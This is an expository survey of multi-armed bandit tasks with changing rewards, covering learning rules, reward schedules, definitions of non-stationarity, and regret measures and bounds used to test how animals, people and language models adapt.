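# Multi-armed bandit tasks with changing rewards as a test of how learning agents adapt

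## The bandit task and why its rewards are made to change

In a multi-armed bandit task, an agent picks one of K options on each trial and receives a reward. Each option's rewards vary randomly around its own average. The agent does not know these averages and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over a set number of trials. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old slang term for a slot machine, because a gambler choosing among slot machines with different odds faces the same problem. The options are called arms, choosing one is a pull, and the total number of trials is the horizon, written T.

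In the simplest version of the task, called stationary, the odds of every arm stay the same throughout. In a non-stationary version, the odds change while the agent is playing, usually without any signal. For example, an arm's odds may drop suddenly or get a little worse on every trial. Real choices often involve such changes. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recommendation systems, whose users' tastes change with fashion. *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex* (Soltani and Koechlin, 2021) describes an animal that has to look for new water sources when its old ones dry up with the season.

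The task comes from both statistics and psychology. In 1933 William Thompson asked how to divide patients between two treatments with unknown success rates so that fewer of them get the worse one. Bandit theory grew from that question, according to the review *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023). Peter Whittle's 1988 paper on "restless" bandits let the arms change even while nobody pulls them. By then psychologists had been running their own version, called reversal learning, for decades. In it, an animal learns which of two options brings food, and then the experimenter swaps them.

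### Exploring and exploiting

Even when the odds are fixed, an agent faces a conflict between exploitation and exploration. Suppose it has pulled each of two arms five times, and the left arm gave a reward twice and the right arm once. Pulling the left arm again uses what the agent has learned so far, which researchers call exploitation. Trying the right arm again is exploration. It will probably bring a little less reward now, but it might reveal that the right arm merely had a bad start. An arm that gives a reward 60% of the time will do so at most once in its first five pulls in about 9% of cases.

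An agent that never explores does badly. In a standard set of simulations of 2,000 random ten-armed problems with fixed odds, an agent that always pulled the arm with the highest estimated reward settled on the best arm in only about a third of the problems. In the others, the best arm gave low rewards on its first tries and the agent never went back to it.

### Estimating and choosing

Most simple learning rules have two parts, one that keeps an estimate Q of each arm's average reward and one that uses the estimates to choose an arm.

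The obvious estimate is the sample average, the sum of the rewards from an arm divided by the number of times the agent has pulled it. The agent does not need to store all those rewards. When a new reward r arrives, the following update gives the same average:

Q := Q + (1/N)(r − Q)

N is the number of pulls of that arm so far, including the latest one. r − Q is the surprise, the difference between the reward received and the reward the agent expected. The agent adds 1/N of the surprise to its estimate, so each new reward changes the estimate by a smaller share of the surprise, such as a half on the second pull and a hundredth on the hundredth.

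The delta rule has the same form with a fixed share:

Q := Q + a(r − Q)

The learning rate a is a constant between 0 and 1. Keeping it constant makes old rewards count less than recent ones, whereas a sample average weights all rewards equally. Under the delta rule, a reward from i pulls ago has weight a(1 − a)^i. With a = 0.1, the latest reward has a weight of 10%, one from ten pulls earlier about 3.5%, and one from fifty pulls earlier about 0.05%.

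The drawback is that the estimate never settles. For an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, a delta rule with a = 0.1 hovers around 0.8 with a typical error of about 0.09, however long the agent plays. The sample average has a typical error of 0.04 after 100 pulls, and this keeps shrinking with more pulls. So the sample average is the better estimator as long as the odds stay fixed.

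For the choosing part there are three common methods:

- **Epsilon-greedy.** The agent pulls the arm with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it pulls an arm at random. With ten arms and ε = 0.1 it can therefore never pull the best arm more than 91% of the time, even after it has found out which one that is.
- **Softmax.** The agent pulls arm k with probability exp(βQ(k)) divided by the sum of exp(βQ(j)) over all arms j. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly choices follow the estimates. If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.2, an agent with β = 5 pulls the worse arm on about 5% of trials, and one with β = 10 on about one trial in 400.
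- **Upper confidence bound, or UCB.** The agent pulls the arm with the largest value of Q(k) + c√(ln t / N(k)), where t is the number of the current trial, N(k) is the number of times it has pulled arm k, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for arms that the agent knows little about.

Epsilon-greedy and softmax try other arms by chance, which researchers call random exploration. UCB uses directed exploration, choosing an arm because the agent has little information about it.

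### What a change does to these rules

In a bandit task with two arms, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.2. After 100 pulls of A, an agent estimates its value at 0.8. The two probabilities then swap. How many more pulls of A will it take for the agent's estimate to fall to 0.5, halfway to the new probability of 0.2?

With the sample average, the agent has about 80 rewards from 100 pulls, and n more pulls add about 0.2n rewards. The estimate reaches 0.5 when

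(80 + 0.2n) / (100 + n) = 0.5

which gives n = 100. With the delta rule and a = 0.1, each pull on average closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the estimate and 0.2. The gap starts at 0.6 and has to shrink to 0.3, so 0.9^n has to fall to one half. That happens after 7 pulls.

The sample average needs as many pulls to get halfway to the new odds as the agent made before the change. That is 100 here, and it would be 10,000 for an agent that had already pulled A 10,000 times. The delta rule needs 7 in both cases. The sample average is more accurate when the odds are fixed because it weights all pulls equally, but this also makes it slow to adjust, so it can do much worse than the delta rule after a change.

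Moving the estimate for A halfway to its new value may also not be enough to make the agent switch. Suppose its estimate for B is still 0.2, from before the swap. An agent that always pulls the arm with the higher estimate will keep pulling A until its estimate for A drops below 0.2. The sample average for A is still 0.35 after 300 further pulls and 0.26 after 900.

A faster learning rate for A does not correct the outdated estimate for B. B has become the good arm, but the agent cannot learn this until it pulls B. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and two arms pulls the arm it thinks is worse on only one trial in 20. With a delta rule (a = 0.1), its two estimates cross after about 23 trials on average, although the estimate for A is halfway to its new value after 7 pulls. With sample averages and five earlier pulls of B, the crossing takes a little over 100 trials. Softmax does slightly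 better because B becomes more likely to be pulled as the estimate for A falls. At β = 5, the chance of pulling B rises from 5% to about 18% once A's estimate is down to 0.5.

In the swap, the agent can notice that A's rewards have dropped. Adapting is harder if A's average reward stays at 0.8 while B's rises from 0.2 to 1, because the rewards the agent gets from A don't reveal the change. UCB's bonus for neglected arms grows very slowly, and the longer the odds have been stable, the longer an improvement in B can go unnoticed. With c = 1 and estimates that match the true averages, a UCB agent pulls B about once every 300 trials around trial 1,000, and less than once every 3,000 trials around trial 10,000.

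Huang and colleagues give a general argument that an algorithm designed for fixed rewards has "little chance to succeed" when the rewards change. To do well between changes, it has to find the best arm quickly and then mostly stop pulling the others. But then it collects too few rewards from those other arms to detect when one of them becomes the best. This same behavior makes the algorithm good on a stationary task, so tuning it away means giving up some reward between changes. Algorithms designed for changing rewards deliberately accept that loss by discounting old rewards or testing for changes, often with some scheduled pulls of every arm.

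Changing rewards make a bandit task hard even for an agent that knows the laws by which they change. In the classical theory, each arm has a state that changes only when the agent pulls it. Niño-Mora explains that Gittins and Jones found an optimal policy for this case, provided that later rewards are discounted by a constant factor per trial. The agent computes an index for each arm from that arm's properties alone and always pulls the arm with the highest index. In Whittle's restless bandits, arms can also change when the agent doesn't pull them, and this result no longer holds. Whittle proposed a similar index, but it generally only approximates the best policy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis later showed that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, even if the arms change in a completely predictable way. Computer scientists consider this stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness.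 In a typical experiment, the agent doesn't know the laws by which the arms change either. Researchers therefore have no general optimal rule to compare a learner against, and they mostly measure how much reward it loses compared with always pulling the arm that is best at that moment.

### Why researchers use it as a test

The bandit task is useful mainly because it is so simple. In a maze or a game of chess, an action changes the situation the agent will face next, so a poor score can come from bad planning as easily as from bad learning. In the usual bandit experiment, the agent's choices don't affect the odds, so it faces the same situation every time and has nothing to plan except how much to explore. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) gives the same reason for using bandits to test language models, since they isolate the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. *DORA Explorer*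 (2026), which proposes a way to make language models explore better, calls the task a minimal "unit test", a programmer's term for a check on one small part of a system.

The experimenter also knows which arm is best on every trial, because they set the odds. Outside a simulation, nobody can say for certain which move a company or a foraging animal should have made. But the best arm is not always the best choice, because a sensible agent will sometimes pull an arm that looks worse in order to learn about it. The experimenter therefore learns very little from a single pull of a worse arm, and needs many trials, preferably across many runs, to tell useful exploration from error.

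A computer can easily simulate thousands of runs for an algorithm. Much of the work with animals can also be automated. In *A cross-species assessment of behavioral flexibility in compulsive disorders*, mice lived in chambers with touch-sensitive screens and did a reversal task there with minimal human intervention, in up to eight chambers at a time.

Changing the rewards helps an experimenter distinguish an agent that has learned which arm is best from one that is merely stuck on that arm. With fixed rewards the two often look the same, because both pull the best arm again and again and get a high score. When a different arm becomes best, the agent that has learned should switch, while the stuck agent will not. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) used two-armed bandits, which exposed regularities in the behavior of language models with few confounds. It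 proposes non-stationary bandits as a next step, to test whether the models can direct their exploration "when stability is not rewarded".

The last advantage is that very different learners can do nearly the same task. Soltani and Koechlin review experiments in which mice, monkeys and people made choices while the chances of reward changed, and the compulsive-disorders study gave a similar reversal task to people and mice. Language models can do the task in text. The version in *Cross-Centaur* (2026), a project that uses language models to model the decisions of individual people, offers four options labeled A to D, awards 0 to 100 points per choice, and runs for 50 choices.

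The task still differs slightly between learners, because written instructions can state whether the rewards will change. The *Cross-Centaur* instructions warn that an option that gives high rewards now may not do so later, while those for a two-option task in the same project say that the rewards will not change. This is the most useful fact about the task. A mouse has to work it out from the rewards, and an algorithm has it only if the designer built it in.

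An algorithm picks an arm directly, while a language model has to write down its choice, and *DORA Explorer* notes that the answer is sometimes malformed. In the tests in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, models that got only a broad objective often committed early to an inferior arm. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave the arms labels whose meaning suggested something about the reward. With these labels, the language models explored less. They scored better if the labels fit the true rewards and much worse if the labels were misleading. Changing the labels would not have affected UCB, which uses them only as indices.

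## Ways the rewards can change

The schedule of a bandit task with changing rewards is the rule for when the arms' average rewards change and by how much. Some schedules mostly test how quickly an agent gives up an arm that has gone bad, while others test whether it keeps checking arms it has stopped using, and an agent can do well on one kind and poorly on the other.

### Reversals

The simplest schedule is a single reversal, in which two arms swap their odds of reward once. The experimenter can then measure how long the agent keeps choosing the formerly best arm, which psychologists call perseveration. With several reversals, the experimenter can also see whether the agent switches faster each time.

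*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) uses data from nine mice that chose between two water spouts. Only one spout gave water, and the spouts swapped roles once a mouse had collected 75% of the rewards in its last 15 choices. Each of the 64 sessions had three reversals in roughly 100 choices. The paper's simulated learners faced random changes instead. Their two arms paid off with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and after every choice there was a 2% chance that these probabilities were shuffled between the arms. A run of 200 choices had about four shuffles, some of which may have left the probabilities unchanged.

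Reversals are harder to adapt to with three arms than with two, because an agent that notices its arm is no longer the best still has to find out which of the others is. In *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty*, Deshmukh and Ramakrishnan (2026) had people choose among three patches that gave a reward on 80%, 15% and 5% of trials. A different patch became the best one every 10 or every 25 trials, depending on the condition.

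### Change points in long runs

Computer scientists usually test algorithms on longer runs with many change points. They call these schedules piecewise-stationary because the odds stay the same between change points. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, ran five-armed bandits for up to 100,000 trials and placed the change points in two ways. In one version, the changes were evenly spaced, with 10 to 3,163 of them in the longest runs. In the other, every trial had the same small probability η of being a change point, so the gaps between changes followed a geometric distribution with an average of 1/η trials. They set η to T^(−ξ), where T is the number of trials and ξ is between 0.3 and 0.8. For T = 100,000, this gives an average of about 10 to 3,160 changes.

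With geometric change points, an agent can't predict the next change from the time since the last one, and the gaps vary a lot. If η is 0.001, the average gap is 1,000 trials, but about one gap in ten is shorter than 100 trials and one in twenty is longer than 3,000. Two changes in quick succession are hard for an algorithm that needs many rewards to notice a change. Proofs about such algorithms often assume that changes never come too close together. Gerogiannis and colleagues object that this spacing is difficult to ensure over long horizons, so they prefer random change points.

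They also varied the size of the changes. In the milder problem, a random number of arms changes at each change point, each by 0.1 to 0.4. In the problem they call the worst case, only the worst arm changes, and it becomes the best arm by a margin of only 0.005 to 0.05. This tests only whether an agent checks neglected arms, because the arm that a good agent has been pulling gives the same rewards as before. The small margin makes the change hard to detect, but an agent that stays on the previous best arm loses at most 0.05 per trial until the next change.

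### Drift

In a drifting task, the averages move a little on every trial, so there is no particular moment at which the agent should notice something. Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, introduced the version that most later work on people has copied. They scanned the brains of 14 people who chose among four slot machines, in two sessions of 150 trials. The average payoff of machine i moved from one trial to the next as follows:

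μ_i(t+1) = λμ_i(t) + (1 − λ)θ + ν_i(t)

The decay λ is 0.9836 and the centre θ is 50. The random step ν_i(t) is drawn separately for every machine and trial from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.8. The payoff the person sees is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ_i(t) and standard deviation 4, then rounded to a whole number of points between 1 and 100.

On each trial, an average moves 1.64% of the way back towards 50 and then takes its random step. This pull is weak, taking about 42 trials to halve the distance, but without it the averages would wander off the scale. In the long run, each average varies around 50 with a standard deviation of about 15.5 points. An agent that knew a machine's average exactly and then ignored the machine for ten trials would typically be wrong by about 8 points, twice the noise in a single payoff. Because the four averages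 also move independently, a person can find out what a machine is currently worth only by playing it, which made the task suitable for studying exploration.

*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 4 and 2.8 as variances. The original gives them as standard deviations, and so does *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, a later study with the same schedule. If they were variances, the payoff noise would have a standard deviation of 2 and the random step one of about 1.7, and the averages would spread only about 9 points around 50. An agent that always pulled the best machine would then earn about 60 points per trial, compared with about 66 in the original task. Zhang and colleagues worked with recorded human data and reward sequences generated in advance, so the mistake may be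 only in the wording, but anyone who rebuilds the task from their description will get a different task.

### Limiting the total change

A theorist who wants a guarantee for more than one schedule can limit how much the averages move in total and leave open how they do it. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards*, measure the total movement over a run like this:

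Σ max_k |μ_k(t) − μ_k(t+1)|, summed over t = 1, …, T − 1

The variation budget V is an upper limit on how much the arms' average rewards can change over a run. The total change is the sum, over trials, of the largest move in any arm's average. Besbes and colleagues illustrate the budget with two schedules for two arms, both with a total change of 3. The averages move throughout the run in one schedule, and only in the first and last thirds in the other. A bound on the loss of reward for a given V applies to every schedule within that budget, including both of these when V is 3.

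The budget allows a rough comparison of very different tasks. When two arms swap reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, each arm's average reward changes by 0.6. Only the largest change counts, so the swap uses 0.6 units of the budget. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the four-armed random walk uses about 12 units over 300 trials, as much as 20 such swaps.

The variation budget V doesn't measure how much an agent has to adapt. Suppose one arm's average reward alternates between 0.1 and 0.2 on every trial while another's stays at 0.8. Over 1,000 trials, V comes to about 100, but the agent never needs to change its choice. The number of change points, the other common measure, has the same weakness and also ignores how large the changes are.

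### Regimes that return

In many of these schedules, an old set of odds never comes back, so an agent loses little by forgetting it. If the environment switches among a few sets of odds, called regimes, an agent benefits from remembering them. Alsomali, Marcolino and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Dynamically Increasing Agents Set-Size in Bayesian Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Framework*, using an algorithm that keeps a separate learner for each regime it has encountered. The algorithm adds a new learner when none of the existing ones fits recent rewards, and goes back to an old one when its regime returns.

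The paper's worked example has three arms, with averages of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 for the first 500 trials and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 for the next 500. The paper calls these mean rewards but labels the arm with the lowest number as the best, so lower is better, as with the server delays in its practical test. If the first set of averages came back at trial 1,001, an algorithm that restarts after each change would have to learn all three again. An algorithm that remembers both sets would only have to work out which one applies, and a few pulls of the first arm, which averages 0.2 in one set and 0.6 in the other, would usually be enough.

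A two-armed task with repeated reversals alternates between two sets of reward odds. An agent that switches arms soon after a reversal may be learning the new odds quickly or recognizing a set it has seen before. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by introducing odds the agent has never encountered.

### Arms that change only when pulled

In all the schedules so far, an arm's rewards can change whether or not the agent pulls it, as in Whittle's restless bandits. In the older setting of Gittins and Jones, only the pulled arm changes, like a berry patch that shrinks only while an animal feeds there. An agent can leave an arm for 1,000 trials and still trust its old estimate, so it never needs to check on neglected arms. The main difficulty is knowing when to leave the current arm.

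Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, add change points to restless arms. Each arm moves at random among several states with different average rewards, and at a change point, the probabilities of moving between states or the rewards themselves change. For example, an arm might give a reward on 90% of trials in one state and 10% in the other, with a 2% chance of switching states on each trial. Its long-run average is 50%, and dozens of trials with mostly rewards followed by dozens with mostly failures are normal. A real change point would shift the long-run average, say from 50% to 70%. A statistical test for changes can easily mistake ordinary movement between states for such a shift, and Li and colleagues describe these false alarms as a main difficulty of the problem.

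### Design choices that affect scores

In the mouse task of Zhu and colleagues, the spouts swap when the animal does well. This avoids a reversal before the animal has learned which spout gives water, when it would have nothing to unlearn. But it also makes the schedule depend on the learner. Suppose a fast mouse makes 2 wrong choices at the start and after each reversal, a slow mouse makes 10, and each then chooses correctly until the next reversal. A mouse needs 12 rewards to reach 75% of 15 choices, so if the count restarts after each reversal, the fast mouse meets a reversal every 14 choices and the slow one every 22. In 100 choices, the fast mouse gets 84 rewards and the slow one 50. If the spouts swapped every 22 choices for both, the fast mouse would get 90. The rule makes the better learner's task harder, so total reward understates the difference between them. Counting errors per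 reversal avoids this problem. In the experiment, each session had three reversals, so faster mice met them sooner rather than more often.

Agents can learn to predict the changes in a regular schedule. If the best arm changes every 25 trials, an agent that plays long enough can learn to count to 25 and switch without waiting for a bad reward. Its score then reflects timing more than learning from rewards. A constant chance of change on every trial, as in the geometric schedule, prevents this, but a performance rule does not fully prevent it because a long run of successes can become a sign that a reversal is near.

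The arms may also be mirror images, as in the mouse task, where one spout gives water exactly when the other doesn't. An agent that knows this learns about both arms from each choice. In the earlier example of a swap between 0.8 and 0.2, such a delta-rule agent can keep its estimate for B at 1 minus its estimate for A. The two estimates then cross after about 7 trials, compared with 23 for the agent that had to pull B to learn about it. An agent can therefore adapt well in a mirrored task without exploring, so a good score is no evidence that it would adapt to four independent random walks.

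Experimenters also have to decide whether all participants get the same sequence of average rewards. Daw and colleagues used three sequences across all their participants. This makes scores easy to compare, but an odd feature of one sequence, such as a machine that stays best for 100 trials, affects everyone who gets it. The *Hybrid neural–cognitive models* study generated a new sequence for each participant, because more varied behavior makes it easier to fit neural networks to the data. With this approach, some participants get easier sequences than others.

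The last choice concerns volatility, which is how often the true averages change, and noise, which is how much single rewards vary around them. Both produce surprises, but an agent should learn faster after a real change and more slowly when rewards are noisy. If an experiment varies only volatility, an agent that learns faster after any run of surprises will look well adapted, although the same habit would reduce its reward in a noisy but stable task.

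Deshmukh and Ramakrishnan therefore varied volatility and noise separately. The best patch changed every 25 or every 10 trials, and the reward probabilities were 80-15-5, 70-20-10 or 60-25-15, giving six combinations. In each, they simulated learners with many different learning rates. The learning rate that earned the most went up with volatility and down with noise. It went down with noise because a single failure is weaker evidence that the best patch has changed when rewards are noisy. In the 80-15-5 condition, a failure is 4.5 times as likely from a patch that is no longer the best as from one that still is (90% on average, against 20%). In the 60-25-15 condition it is only twice as likely (80% against 40%), so an agent needs slightly more than two failures to learn as much as it would from one in the 80-15-5 condition.

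Adding noise this way also shrinks the best patch's lead over the next best, from 65 percentage points in the quietest condition to 35 in the noisiest, so choosing the wrong patch loses less reward in the noisiest condition. A task with normally distributed payoffs avoids this problem because the experimenter can widen the spread of payoffs without changing the averages.

### What "non-stationary" means

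Researchers usually call a bandit non-stationary if its reward distributions change over time. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, argue that this definition is unsound because the same bandit can count as either stationary or non-stationary, depending on how one describes it.

In one example, arm 1 always pays off with probability 0.8. For arm 2, the computer in effect tosses a fair coin before every trial, setting the probability of a payoff to 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Described this way, arm 2's probability changes on half of all trials, so the bandit is non-stationary. But the rewards from arm 2 are independent coin tosses, so one can equally well say that it always pays off with probability 0.5, which makes the bandit stationary. No agent could find out which description is right, because both give every sequence of rewards the same probability.

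The rewards alone do not determine the reward distribution on a given trial. In the extreme, one can describe each trial as having its own distribution, which puts all its weight on the reward that occurs. Almost any bandit would then count as non-stationary. The variation budget also depends on the description chosen. Over 1,000 trials, arm 2 has a variation budget of about 500 under one description and 0 under the other.

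Liu and colleagues propose a definition that refers only to rewards. A bandit is stationary if the rewards from any list of arms have the same joint distribution whichever distinct trials the agent pulls them on, and non-stationary otherwise. In a stationary bandit, the chances of any series of results may depend on which arms the agent pulls but not on when it pulls them.

Under this definition the coin-tossing bandit is stationary, because pulls of arm 2 give independent fair tosses whenever they take place. In a variant from the same paper, the computer tosses the coin again with probability q on each trial and otherwise leaves it as it is. With q = 0.02, two pulls of arm 2 give the same result 99% of the time if they are on consecutive trials, but only about 57% of the time if they are 100 trials apart. The joint distribution of rewards depends on when the pulls take place, so the bandit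 is non-stationary. Looking at each trial separately would not show this, because arm 2 pays off with probability 0.5 on every trial if the results of the others are unknown. With q = 0, the computer tosses the coin once and the result stands for the whole run. Any two pulls then match, however far apart they are, so the bandit is stationary, as it should be for an arm with fixed but unknown odds.

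Liu and colleagues also prove that, under their definition, two bandits that give every possible agent the same experience are either both stationary or both non-stationary. This isn't true of a natural alternative definition, under which a bandit is stationary if it has some description in which the distributions never change. For example, suppose two bandits each have two arms that pay off half the time. In the first, a separate coin flip decides each arm's payoff on every trial. The second works the same way on odd trials, but on even trials one flip decides both payoffs. The second bandit is non-stationary under the alternative definition, because the link between the arms comes and goes. But an agent sees only the payoff of the arm it pulls, so it can't detect the link, and both bandits are stationary under the definition of Liu and colleagues.

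The new definition classifies bandits only as stationary or non-stationary, so a bandit with q = 0.0001 counts as non-stationary even though most runs of 1,000 trials would contain no new toss. It also conflicts with the usage of Li and colleagues, who treat restless arms as stationary between change points. Their arms move among states so that rewards close in time are more alike than distant ones, which alone makes a bandit non-stationary under the definition of Liu and colleagues. Finally, the new definition assumes that the agent's choices do not affect the rewards that the arms would give, so it excludes arms that change only when pulled and the mouse task, where the animal's own success triggers the reversal. Besbes and colleagues make the same assumption for the variation budget.

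## How adaptation is scored and how good a score is possible

An agent's total reward depends partly on how high the arms' rewards were, so researchers usually report regret instead, the expected reward the agent lost compared with a reference policy. Two reference policies are common when rewards change, and the same agent can score well against one and poorly against the other.

### Static and dynamic regret

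Static regret compares the agent with the best single arm, the one that would have earned the most if the agent had pulled it on every trial. Dynamic regret compares the agent with whichever arm is best on each trial. If μ_k(t) is the average reward of arm k on trial t, and a(t) is the arm the agent pulls, then

static regret = max_k Σ μ_k(t) − Σ μ_a(t)(t)

dynamic regret = Σ [max_k μ_k(t) − μ_a(t)(t)]

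with all sums running over the T trials.

Suppose arm A gives a reward with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.2 for 50 trials, and then they swap for another 50. Pulling A throughout earns an expected 40 + 10 = 50 rewards, and so does pulling B throughout. An agent that never leaves A has a static regret of 0, as does one that chooses by coin toss on every trial, although neither adapts. Both have a dynamic regret of 30. An agent that moves from A to B ten trials after the swap earns an expected 74 rewards, which gives it a static regret of −24 and a dynamic regret of 6.

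Besbes and colleagues note that the gap between the two references can grow in proportion to T. In this example, the gap is 0.3T whenever the swap comes halfway through the run.

*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) points out that a stable environment with a few corrupted stretches can look exactly like one that changes. If the unusual stretches are faults in the data, an agent should probably not adapt to them. Static regret is still useful in this case because it rewards the agent for ignoring them. A test of adaptation needs dynamic regret, so "regret" alone means dynamic regret from here on.

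Both formulas use the arms' true averages instead of the rewards the agent happened to get, which removes a lot of luck from the score. In 50 pulls of an arm that gives a reward 80% of the time, the number of rewards has a standard deviation of 2.8, almost half of the 6 rewards that the late switcher loses.

### Measures taken around a change

Regret adds up every kind of loss. To see how an agent reacts to a change, researchers look at the trials just after it. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, used most of the common measures on a two-armed task:

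- Perseveration length is the number of consecutive trials after a reversal on which the agent keeps pulling the formerly best arm.
- Switch latency is the number of trials until the agent first pulls the new best arm. With two arms this is nearly the same thing as perseveration length. With three or more, an agent can leave the old arm at once and still take a long time to find the new one.
- Regret in a window is the expected reward lost in, for example, the first 20 trials after the change.
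- The win-stay rate is the share of rewarded trials after which the agent repeats its choice, and the lose-shift rate is the share of unrewarded trials after which it changes its choice. Wang and colleagues leave out pairs of trials with a change between them.

These definitions can fail in some cases. In the task of Wang and colleagues, the odds move among 80-20, 50-50 and 20-80, and no set of odds lasts longer than 16 trials. Yet one language model had an average perseveration length of 19.6 trials when the sets came in a fixed order and 27.4 when the order was random. This is possible only if the count continues into later stretches, where the old arm may be the best one again. With a random order, the same set of odds can also return after a 50-50 stretch, which should happen about a quarter of the times an unequal set begins. The formula then counts pulls of the correct arm as perseveration,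 which may partly explain why perseveration rose under the random order while regret after the changes fell.

For algorithms that raise an explicit alarm, researchers also report detection delay, the number of trials from the change to the alarm. The delay means little without the rate of false alarms, since an algorithm that raises an alarm on every trial has no delay. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) gives the usual rule that the number of samples a test needs to confirm a change grows as log(1/δ)/Δ², where Δ is the size of the change and δ the allowed chance of error. A change half as large takes four times as many samples. In a bandit, these samples have to be pulls of the arm that changed, so if the agent pulls that arm on one trial in 20, the delay in trials is 20 times the number of samples.

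Detecting a change late, or even missing it, isn't always a fault. Gafni and colleagues argue that a learner that sees every outcome should not try to detect every change, because small or brief ones have little effect on its performance. The same holds for bandits. If a neglected arm becomes better than the chosen one by 0.02 for 100 trials, an agent that misses this loses 2 expected rewards, while confirming such a small difference takes thousands of pulls.

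### Equal regret from different faults

Suppose the arms again pay off with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and they reverse every 50 trials. One agent keeps pulling the wrong arm for 10 trials after each reversal and then makes no mistakes, so it loses 10 × 0.6 = 6 expected rewards per block. A second agent switches at once but pulls the wrong arm on one trial in five, at random, for the whole block, so it loses 50 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 6. The two agents have the same total regret, although only the first is slow to adapt.

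A third agent follows a strict win-stay, lose-shift rule. On the good arm it gets a reward and stays 80% of the time, and on the bad arm it gets no reward and switches 80% of the time. Whichever arm it is on, it has an 80% chance of choosing the good one next. So from the second trial of a block onward it makes as many errors as the careless agent, although it reacts to every outcome.

| Agent | Reward lost per block | Perseveration length | Reward lost in first 10 trials | Correct choices late in the block | Lose-shift rate |
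|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists for 10 trials, then perfect | 6.0 | 10 | 6.0 | 100% | 5% |
| Errs at random on one trial in five | 6.0 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 80% | 50% |
| Strict win-stay, lose-shift | 6.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 80% | 100% |

Perseveration length separates the first agent from the other two but hardly separates those two from each other. The lose-shift rate does separate them, but it can also mislead. The careless agent's rate of 50% looks like a response to failure, even though this agent ignores outcomes. It shifts after half of its failures because they come disproportionately from the wrong arm, which it usually leaves on the next trial because its errors are rare.

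The tie in regret also depends on the block length. With blocks of 200 trials, the persistent agent still loses 6 per block, but the careless one loses 24. With blocks of 20, they lose 6 and 2.4. A ranking by total regret can therefore change when the schedule changes.

### How small the loss can be

No learner can achieve zero regret on every task. Theorists have worked out how the unavoidable regret grows in the worst case, meaning that for any learner, the class of tasks they study includes at least one on which that learner has this much regret.

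When the reward odds are fixed, the difficulty comes from noise. An agent needs about 1/ε² pulls to tell that one arm is better than another by ε. If it divides T trials evenly among K arms, it can't reliably detect a lead of about √(K/T). An agent that can't tell which arm is better loses about that much on most trials, so its total loss over T trials is of order √(KT).

If there are N evenly spaced change points, and nothing learned before a change helps afterwards, the run consists of N + 1 separate problems, each T/(N + 1) trials long. The loss is about √(KT/(N + 1)) on each problem and about √(K(N + 1)T) in total. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this with an explicit constant, (σ/27)√((K − 1)(N + 1)T), where σ measures the noise. With two arms, σ = 0.5, nine changes and 100,000 trials, this bound is only about 19 expected rewards, but it would be 500 without the factor of 1/27.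 So these bounds are a poor guide to the size of the loss on a given task. They are more useful for showing how the loss grows, which is that quadrupling the number of trials doubles it if the number of changes stays the same.

The proof uses tasks that all change at the same moments, so the bound applies even to an agent that knows when the changes come. Huang and colleagues think the main difficulty is reacting to unknown change points, and that a bound that ignores this can be too low. In the worst case, though, the bound is too low by at most a logarithmic factor, because some algorithms come that close to it without knowing when the changes come.

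Even without noise, changes make an agent lose about as much reward, but for a different reason. Suppose there are two arms, every pull shows the arm's exact value, and each of the N changes makes the neglected arm the better one. If the agent checks the neglected arm on a share p of the T trials, the checks take up pT trials, and the next check comes about 1/p trials after each change. The total number of trials lost, pT + N/p, is smallest at p = √(N/T), where it equals 2√(NT). With ten changes in 100,000 trials, the agent should check on 1% of trials, and it loses about 1,000 trials to checks and another 1,000 before it notices the changes.

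Jones, Brennan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means*, do the same balancing with noise and K arms and arrive at √(KNT). The gap between the arms does not appear in the result. When the gap is small, each check loses little reward, but the agent needs many more pulls to learn anything.

For the variation budget V, which limits how far the averages can move in total, Besbes and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). In their proof, an opponent divides the run into batches of equal length B. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm gives a reward with probability 1/2 + ε and the rest with probability 1/2. The opponent sets ε ≈ √(K/B), about the largest value at which the agent still can't find the good arm within a batch. Shorter batches allow a larger ε, which hurts the agent more, but each new batch uses up about ε of the budget. The opponent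 therefore picks the shortest batches that the budget allows, B ≈ K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3).

With two arms, a million trials and V = 1, the batches are about 12,600 trials long, ε is about 0.013 and the loss is of order 12,600. If the odds were fixed, the loss would be of order √(KT), or about 1,400.

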